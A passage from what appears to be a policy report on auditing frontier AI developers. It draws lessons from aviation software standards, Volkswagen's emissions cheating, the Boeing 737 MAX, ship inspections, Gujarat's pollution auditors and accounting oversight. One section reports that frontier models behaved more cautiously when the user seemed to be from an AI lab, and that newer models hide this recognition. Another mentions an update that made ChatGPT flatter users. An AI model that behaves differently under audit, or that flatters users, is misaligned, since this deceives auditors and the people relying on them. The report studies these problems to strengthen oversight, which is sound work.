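| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
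| C | Major: discomfort or injuries, much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: an inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check requires only that someone other than the author verify the work. That person can be a colleague, so the check is much weaker than an audit by an outsider. The FAA, or someone acting for it, usually reviews the project too, from the first plans to the final evidence.

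Most of the objectives concern how developers work. They write down what the software must do, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement.

The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. For a program that sounds an alarm if the plane is low and its wheels are up, level C tests must run every instruction at least once. Level B tests must also produce both outcomes, alarm and no alarm, which takes two tests. At level A, the developers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with wheels up (alarm), low with wheels down (no alarm), and high with wheels up (no alarm). A real flight-control program has thousands of such decisions.

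The airlines' safety record suggests that the approach works, though no controlled experiment has compared aircraft built with and without it. The approach depends on people writing software line by line. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, and no engineer can identify which ones carry out a given requirement. AI developers could still follow its requirements for planning, record-keeping and review.

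### Standards that come late or measure the wrong thing

Standards often arrive long after the technology. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, reached the market in the 1990s. By 2007, makers were fitting it to 20.2% of cars and 49.4% of light trucks, but the United States did not require it on all of them until the 2012 model year. Some of the delay gave regulators time to gather evidence. Kahane explains that NHTSA could not measure the effect of stability control in its 2004 study because too few cars with it had been on the road long enough. An old standard can also keep a better product out. Europeans had for years used headlights that dim only the part of the beam facing other cars, but American drivers could not have them until 2022, when NHTSA changed rules written for separate high and low beams.

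A standard can also use the wrong measure. The early American test for air bags crashed an unbelted dummy the size of an average man into a wall at up to 30 miles an hour. To pass, makers built bags that inflated with great force, and these killed some children and small women who sat close to them, often in minor crashes. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to air bags, though air bags saved many more people than they killed (2,930 in 2012 alone, by Kahane's estimate). In 1997 the agency allowed bags that inflated with less force, and it later added dummies of small women and children to the tests.

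Volkswagen went further. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that software in the company's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed for years even though the standard was binding, precise and easy to measure. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

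### Boeing: who checks, and what they look at

The 737 MAX shows how a manufacturer can satisfy a sound standard on paper. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it pitched too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered the software, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, yet MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing could argue this was allowed because it had classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic". It had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The House transport committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten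 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing later quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail, and key FAA officials did not know.

Boeing also did much of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so the law lets it delegate the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 survey the committee obtained, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

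By most accounts, the MCAS software met its written requirements. A supplier can meet every objective in DO-178C and still deliver dangerous software if the requirements are wrong or if somebody misjudged the severity of a failure. The standard's objectives all depend on that judgement of severity, but the standard includes no test of it.

Boeing's next crisis began in its factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at Boeing's plant the previous September so that others could repair some rivets, and that the plane had left the plant without the four bolts that hold the panel in place. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever anyone removed such a part, and the record would have triggered an inspection, but nobody had made one. An auditor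 who reviewed the plane's paperwork would have found nothing wrong unless she already knew that the record was missing.

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage. According to *The New York Times* in March 2024, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13. The auditors watched people work on the factory floor. At Spirit they saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use washing-up liquid as a lubricant. Written records were unlikely to show either practice.

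Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate that June that his agency had been "too focused on paperwork audits and not focused enough on inspections". The FAA put more inspectors into the factories and limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 2025 that the FAA had contributed to the accident because its audits and enforcement had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with its records of removed parts. Later that year the FAA returned some of the delegated work to Boeing, letting it issue the final certificates for some new planes in alternate weeks.

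The detailed standards for aircraft did not remove the problem Michael Power described in hospitals and universities, but they gave the FAA specific requirements to enforce once it inspected the work. Its inspectors could say that a mechanic had departed from a written instruction, and the agency could hold back production until Boeing improved.

### When a workable standard is possible

The successful standards set a limit on something that a laboratory can measure reliably, much as Coglianese and Lazer require of a performance rule. Regulators also knew how the measured property related to harm. They had thousands of crash records for seat belts, and they could derive the one-in-a-billion target from the history of aircraft accidents. The products also stayed similar enough for the rules to remain useful. A performance rule can remain useful through large design changes as long as the danger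 takes the same form. For example, cars still have to stop, even though an electric car's motor has almost nothing in common with a 1968 Ford's engine.

Frontier AI partly meets the first of these conditions. Testers can count how many of 20 trial cyberattacks a model completes. But the count depends on what tools they give the model, how long they let it run and how well they instruct it, so another team might get a higher count from the same model. A standard could specify all of these details, but developers might then prepare for that exact test, as Volkswagen did.

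The link to harm is weaker still. For everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, researchers can collect cases and see which test results predict them. For the severe risks that safety frameworks address, no record shows how much the danger grows when a model completes 15 attacks instead of 2. Car regulators learned from deaths in older cars, but nobody wants to wait for AI catastrophes to get the same kind of evidence.

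Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that the technology be stable. NHTSA needed years of driving before it could evaluate electronic stability control, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in that period. A limit chosen for today's chatbots may miss the main danger from systems that act on their own for days. The European Union has already had to postpone parts of its AI law while its standards bodies were still writing the standards.

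These difficulties mostly concern how models behave. How a company handles its models changes more slowly and is easier to check. A government could require two people to approve any copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or require developers to keep test records for five years. It could also forbid staff outside the test team from using a new version until its tests end, which would bind Lax as well as Strict. Two competent checkers would agree on whether a company had complied with any of these rules. The limit on trial cyberattacks is much harder to write, because nobody yet has the evidence to choose the number.

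## How often to audit

Suppose a law barred staff outside the test team from using a new version of an AI system until testing ended, and a developer began breaking that law the day after its auditor left. If the auditor returns a year later, the breach will have lasted a year, and the public will have relied on a clean report throughout. Yearly audits are common, both for the EU's largest platforms and in Illinois's legislation on frontier developers.

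### What an interval does

Here, a lapse is any period in which a company fails to meet one of the auditor's criteria. Suppose lapses begin at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. Suppose also that the auditor returns every *T* years and finds every lapse, and that the company repairs it at once. A lapse is equally likely to begin at any moment between two audits, so it lasts *T*/2 on average. If *rT* is small, the chance that an interval contains a lapse is about *rT*, so the company spends about *rT*/2 of its time in an undetected lapse.

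For a company that lapses once in ten years, *r* is 0.1. With a yearly audit, it spends about 5% of its time in an undetected lapse, or 18 days a year. With a quarterly audit, that falls to 1.25%, or four to five days. Engineers use the same formula under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, to decide how often to run proof tests. For example, a shutoff valve in a chemical plant can jam without anyone noticing because it is used only in emergencies, so someone has to close it periodically to check that it still moves.

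An auditor who samples records and interviews some of the staff will miss some lapses. Suppose audits take place at intervals of *T*, and each finds a given lapse with probability *d*. The first audit comes *T*/2 after the lapse begins, on average. Finding the lapse takes 1/*d* audits on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average, and each audit after the first adds *T*. The lapse therefore lasts *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1), or *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), on average. If each audit finds half of all lapses, a lapse lasts an average of 18 months with yearly audits and four and a half months with quarterly audits.

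| Average life of a lapse, in months | Audit finds 9 in 10 | Audit finds half | Audit finds 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 7.3 | 18 | 114 |
| Quarterly audit | 1.8 | 4.5 | 28.5 |
| Monthly audit | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

A thorough yearly audit can therefore beat a superficial monthly one (7.3 months against 9.5). Auditors with a fixed budget face this choice because more frequent audits leave less time for each one.

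The formula often overstates the chance of finding a lapse because it treats audits as independent. An auditor who misses something once may well miss it again for the same reason. For a fault that the criteria leave out, such as the untreated wash water at Jensen Farms, *d* is zero, and the farm would probably have passed every audit even with twelve a year.

The formula also works only if the company repairs whatever the auditor finds. More frequent audits would have done little about Boeing's missing records unless the FAA had also made Boeing fix the problem. And some lapses do all their damage at once, so the audit has to come beforehand. If a thief copies a model's weights in an afternoon, an auditor who arrives the next morning can report the security hole, but she can't get the weights back.

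### Ships and their records

Audits at fixed intervals are easy to write into law, but companies can easily prepare for them. Under a risk-based schedule, auditors visit more often where they expect more problems. They can also arrive unannounced, so that companies have no time to prepare, or wait to audit until after an event such as an accident or a new product launch.

Port inspectors combine several of these. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most of Europe's coastal states, inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* gives each class of ship its own time window for the next inspection.

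| Class | Which ships | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Five or more points on a scale of risk factors | After 5–6 months |
| Standard risk | All the others | After 10–12 months |
| Low risk | Good record on every count | After 24–36 months |

Inspectors may board a ship once its inspection window opens, and must board at the next opportunity once the window closes. Serious events, such as a collision on the way to port, trigger an extra inspection whatever the ship's class. The port authority decides whether less clear warning signs justify one. Every inspection, including an extra one, restarts the wait for the next window.

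The points come from a ship's general features and its history, according to BIMCO (2018), an association of shipowners. A ship of any type or age can reach the low-risk class, but Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, lists demanding conditions: no more than five deficiencies at any inspection in the past 36 months, no detention in that time, and an operating company with a good record. (A deficiency is a departure from the rules, and a detained ship may not sail until its worst deficiencies are fixed.) A clean record saves owners several inspections, which gives them a commercial reason to keep their ships in order.

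Ships seem to improve after an inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, which include 874 repeat inspections. Inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will tend to look better at the next even if nobody has learned anything. The comparison also included only inspected ships, so the figure doesn't show what would have happened without inspections.

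Past records also help to predict which ships are dangerous. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives inspection results by flag, the country where a ship is registered. Over three years, inspectors detained ships at 32% of inspections under Cameroon's flag (44 of 138) and about 1% under Denmark's (15 of 1,163). If inspectors had visited both fleets equally often, they would have spent much of their time on sound ships.

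In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 (4.18%). The detention rate has risen two years in a row and is well above its pre-pandemic level. This doesn't prove that the schedule has failed, because inspectors who choose the worst ships will detain more of them. But the Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, where no schedule of port inspections will reach them. If AI audits followed public releases, they would similarly miss a model that a company uses only internally.

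### More visits, better targets or surprise

Ship inspectors apply binding standards, as did the inspectors in the best studies of inspection frequency. These studies therefore show the effect of inspections when the criteria are already settled.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested whether workplace inspections do any good. It compared 409 firms in dangerous industries that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable change in sales, employment or credit ratings.

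The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, rates this evidence as moderate despite the random selection. The researchers did not know the full pool from which the state had drawn the firms, and inspectors had some freedom to skip firms on the list, so the researchers picked comparison firms that matched on industry, region and similar features. The result is still fairly convincing because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Underreporting alone seems unlikely to explain the fall in injuries, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding mostly those would probably have reduced the cost of claims by less than the number of claims.

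The Californian study compares one inspection with none, so it can't show whether two are better than one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) came closer in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of polluting plants, but those plants complied only slightly more.

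The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong places. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. The random inspections turned up fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from a model of how the regulator behaves, and they did not measure it directly, but the weak effect of the extra visits is an experimental result. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about what each plant emitted, so better measurements would have improved its choices further. (An earlier experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013, changed who chose and paid the plants' auditors instead of how often they came.)

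The random visits in California seem to have worked better, perhaps because they reached firms that inspectors would not otherwise have visited. In Gujarat, the regulator was already visiting the worst plants often. An extra visit is probably most useful where nobody has looked for a long time or where someone has good reason to suspect trouble.

One study found a slightly lower death rate among patients admitted to hospitals during unannounced inspections. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors unannounced every 18 to 36 months, and they stay for a week. Michael Barnett and colleagues used records from 2008 to 2012 to compare elderly and disabled patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21%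 of 1,462,339 patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

The effect is small and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. However, when the team assigned random survey dates to the hospitals a thousand times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. If the effect is real, about 290 fewer patients died in the survey weeks than expected. Nobody knows what staff did differently. Infections, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital and two measures of patient safety did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

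Staff seem to have gone back to normal after the surveyors left. A survey every 18 to 36 months covers one week in roughly 78 to 156. If the benefit lasts only for the visit, doubling the number of surveys would improve only one more week in that period. The prospect of a surprise visit may also keep hospitals more careful all year. The study could not have detected this, because it compared each hospital only with itself a few weeks earlier or later.

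The result also suggests that unannounced inspections have limits. Surveyors who arrive without notice can see a hospital's records before anyone has tidied them, but by the second day the staff know about the inspection. What the surveyors see then is probably somewhat better than an ordinary week.

### A yearly audit of a changing model

Frontier AI changes much faster than a ship or a hospital. Unless its developer improves it or progress stops, a model that leads the world at one yearly audit will be about a year behind the best models by the next, and so close to no longer counting as frontier. A developer could also release a model in February and withdraw it in November, and an auditor who comes each January would never examine it.

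Even if a model stays the same, changes to the system around it can change how it behaves for users. A developer can rewrite the instructions the model gets before each conversation, relax a filter, give it a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues call the result configuration drift, and warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to withdraw it three days later. An auditor who checked yearly or even monthly would probably have missed it.

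Suppose a developer changes its system once a week, and one change in fifty weakens a safeguard. That gives about one lapse a year. If a yearly audit finds half of the lapses present, each lasts 18 months on average, so about 1.5 safeguards (one lapse a year × 1.5 years) are weakened at any given time. With quarterly audits, that number falls to about 0.4. A weekly automatic check that found nine in ten would leave each lapse in place for about four days on average. These figures are invented, and a more careful developer would have fewer lapses. But even a yearly audit that found every lapse would leave each one in place for six months on average.

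A risk-based schedule would help less with AI developers than with ships. A ship stays much the same from year to year, but a developer with three clean audits may be about to release a model that can do things no earlier one could. Auditors can still learn something from a developer's record, because a company's habits carry over, but a clean record is a poor reason to wait 36 months before the next audit.

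There are also few frontier developers, so the Gujarat lesson about targeting applies mostly within each company. A developer has many systems besides its best-known product: unfinished versions, internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for a single customer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the most visible or best-behaved of these and miss a riskier one. An auditor who returned to the same flagship product every quarter would repeat that mistake each time. A list of all the company's systems, what each is allowed to do and what has changed since the last audit would help her decide which to examine, just as good emissions data would have helped the Indian regulator choose which plants to inspect.

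Surprise is also harder to achieve, because the model as well as the staff may behave differently during an audit. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models' reasoning before an answer sometimes revealed that they had recognised the user. This is no longer visible in newer models, so an auditor would have more trouble spotting it.

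Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". An auditor could do this by examining a random selection of real conversations, if users' privacy allowed it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right that ordinary conversations will rarely include the dangerous requests an auditor most wants to know about. But they would show whether the model behaves with ordinary users as it did in the tests, which affects how far the auditor can trust the tests.

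### Checks at three speeds

One audit interval can't suit everything a developer does. If something lapses once in ten years, a yearly audit leaves it in an undetected lapse 5% of the time. If it lapses ten times a year, the auditor would have to check every three or four days to get the same 5%. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose setting the frequency of each check according to how fast its subject changes.

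| What changes | When to check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, plans for incidents | Once or twice a year | A deep review |
| Training runs, releases, later retraining, incidents | Whenever one happens | A review of whether the safeguards were in place and the decision was sound |
| The model's behaviour in use, its settings, how people use it | All the time | Software that logs changes and raises an alarm |

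The proposal would also limit when a finding holds between audits. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers reach it. An auditor might report that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, provided that it is version 4.2 and a particular filter is on. If the developer switched that filter off for a large customer, the finding would lapse for that customer until someone had reviewed the change. Findings could also expire after a set time. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to have its approval amended.

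This is a clear improvement on a yearly report that remains formally valid whatever happens. In the earlier example, if a monitor detected the weakened filter overnight and the developer acted on the alarm, the lapse would last about a day instead of 18 months.

The hard part is deciding which changes to a system should cancel an audit finding. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike financial auditing, has no agreed threshold for this. No finding would last a week if every small edit cancelled it, and they warn auditors against overreacting. But if only large changes counted, a developer could make ten small ones without triggering a review and end up with a very different system. A binding standard could set the threshold. Without one, the auditor and the developer have to negotiate it, and the developer has an obvious interest in setting it high.

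Automatic monitoring also needs more precise criteria than a human auditor does. Software can detect that a filter's setting differs from the one the auditor approved, but it can't determine whether the approved setting was safe. So the fastest checks can mostly confirm that a system hasn't changed since the audit. They add little if the auditor's judgement was wrong, or if she measured the system against a lax promise.

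Event-triggered reviews have a different weakness, because the developer usually knows about the event first. Everyone can see a public release, but a training run or an internal incident can stay secret unless the developer reports it or the auditor has access to its records. An auditor who wants to prevent harm from a release also has to finish her review beforehand, and the developer will want her to hurry.

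Cost also limits how often audits can happen. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a limited audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous access would cost several million dollars a year. They thought extensive continuous monitoring might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. The sums are probably small for a frontier developer, but the time is a bigger obstacle. If each review takes six weeks and the company releases a model every two months, the auditor is there most of the year. It may then be simpler for the auditor to stay as an embedded assessor.

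## Who may be an auditor, and who pays

An assessor who spends most of the year working inside one developer probably earns most of her income from it. If she writes a harsh report, she may lose the contract, and both she and the developer know it. The public relies on the report but doesn't choose or pay her, and has little way of telling whether she did the job well.

A company that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors score a developer's safeguards out of 100, and their scores follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of σ. If the developer sounds out three auditors and hires the most generous, it can expect a score about 0.85σ too high. With precise criteria, σ might be 2 points and the developer would gain about 1.7 points by shopping around, whereas vague criteria might raise σ to 10 points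 and the gain to about 8.5.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made much the same argument about credit ratings in 2009. In their model, every rating agency is honest, but shopping for ratings still inflates them, and does so more when the asset is complex. So the right to choose an auditor benefits a company most when no binding standard limits how far auditors can differ. X may have been shopping when it replaced FTI after the negative conclusions on systemic risk, though companies also change auditors over price.

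### Rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled home loans into bonds could show a planned bond to several agencies and hire whichever offered the best grade. Moody's, one of the three big agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis.

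Payment was only part of the problem. The agencies also assumed in their models that house prices would not fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds paid for their ratings too, and those ratings held up much better. Two differences probably mattered. A few banks brought most of the mortgage bond business, so losing one client hurt more, and mortgage bonds were so complex that an agency could defend quite different grades.

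Frontier AI also has few clients and a complex product. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the rating agencies' mistakes, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from Gujarat. From 1996, the state required certain industrial plants to hire an auditor, who was supposed to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

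Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the board and 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose which plants would switch.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The board, at random |
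| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges measured again for a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Auditors in the new system knew that someone might re-check their work but not when. The researchers also sent re-checkers to plants in the old system to measure how accurate the auditors' readings were there. Auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, so differences in method could not easily explain a large and consistent gap between their readings.

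Under the old system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* states that 29% of audit reports falsely showed a plant within the limits. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and the plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%.

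The limits and penalties had not changed, so the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the board to receive accurate reports and act on them. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that the board used the new data to enforce the law. In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits generally, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

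Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is much stronger evidence than the history of the rating agencies. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. A state that copied only the central pool might get much less than 80%.

Gujarat also had a binding standard, which limited particulates (soot and dust) to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust. If an auditor reported 145 when the chimney emitted 300, an engineer with the right instrument could prove the report false. The experiment therefore shows how much independence adds to a standard. If the law had asked only for "reasonable" emissions, an auditor could have passed a dirty plant without falsifying anything, and the re-checker could only have offered a different opinion.

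Random assignment and central payment would still have removed the auditor's motive to please the plant. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses would have been much harder to run, because they need a right answer to compare with the auditor's. An AI audit has some questions with right answers, such as whether a test took place before a release, and all four reforms could work for those.

### A certifier that never tested the product

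An auditor can also fail because nobody requires it to check the right things. In the European Union, governments designate private firms, called notified bodies, to certify medical devices. The manufacturer picks one and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, picked the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

PIP's approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. French officials found the industrial gel in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

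The certifier had to assess PIP's design documents and quality system and visit periodically. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it wasn't buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to visit unannounced, test devices or read business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that it had.

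The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since 2021, fills most of those gaps. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices every year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, at which they test a sample of the products. As a rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same certificate, and a notified body must tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application. These last two rules make it harder to shop for a lenient certifier.

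Manufacturers still choose and pay their auditors. The PIP case, which critics often cite against this arrangement, is weaker evidence on payment than Gujarat. PIP deceived its certifier, and an auditor paid from a central pool could have made the same eight announced visits and missed the same gel. The more direct lesson from PIP is that someone had to tell the auditor to test the implant. EU lawmakers could do that fairly easily because the approved design specified which gel should be inside.

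### Inspecting the auditors

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and in 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies. These firms must register with the board and may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The audited company still pays the auditor, but a committee of its independent directors must do the hiring, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts.

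The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms, the table gives the share of inspected audits in which inspectors found serious deficiencies. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters, and the latest from Flook (2026).

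| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In the 2025 inspections, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates, at 34% and 33%. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse still. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the board's staff found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected.

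In a deficient audit, the auditor vouched for the accounts without doing enough to know whether they were right. The accounts are not necessarily false, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. A rate of one in four, twenty years after Enron, suggests that large, licensed and well-paid auditors still cut corners when the client pays, even though they know inspectors may read their files.

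The fall in the deficiency rate to 8% may be real. EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64 in a year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on this, because the trend since 2022 would have led to about 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement the year before, but published none this time. Ellis (2026) describes the PCAOB as under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration, with its leadership replaced and its budget reduced within a year. The deficiency rate alone can't show whether the audits improved a great deal or the inspectors became more lenient. Someone would have to re-inspect a sample of the files to find out.

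There is some independent evidence that these inspections work. Certain countries refused to let American inspectors examine their audit firms, and in 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries differ in other ways, but auditors who report more of their clients' problems are probably yielding less to pressure from those clients.

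The board can also publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm has not addressed them within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) did so in September 2026, when it released withheld parts of two earlier reports. This gives firms a reason to fix their methods before the deadline, while the criticisms are still private.

PCAOB inspectors check an auditor's work against auditing standards, and the auditor checks the accounts against accounting rules. An equivalent body for AI would at first have few standards of either kind. It could still check that an auditor had disclosed her conflicts, had seen the evidence she cited and had drawn a conclusion that followed from it. Jensen Farms' auditor might have passed such a review, since he recorded that the antimicrobial was missing and applied his firm's scoring rules.

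### California's rules for AI auditors

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, one of them, AB 1405, will prohibit anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

CalMatters' text of *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework would probably count, because California already requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. An audit that checks only whether a developer has kept the White House pledge probably would not count.

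To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure, including the standards it uses. It doesn't have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills as a group, but the auditor decides whether its team meets that requirement unless the agency adds its own rules. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

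The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee from the audited company doesn't count as one. It may not audit anything it designed, built or operated for the company. It may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

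That 12-month bar applies only to people who come from the company. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but may accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred such moves for 12 months, but legislators removed that provision. The omission matters in a small field where developers can usually pay more than non-profits, because an auditor who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient now. US law forbids an accounting firm to audit a company for a year if a member of its audit team has become, for example, the company's chief financial officer.

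The audit report must set out the scope, the results and their basis, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limits, including anything the auditor could not see. This is probably the most useful requirement, since it prevents an auditor from presenting a narrow audit as a broad one. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

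Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's rules. Auditors must use "widely recognized industry standards" as their criteria to the extent that appropriate ones are available, but few are available for frontier AI.

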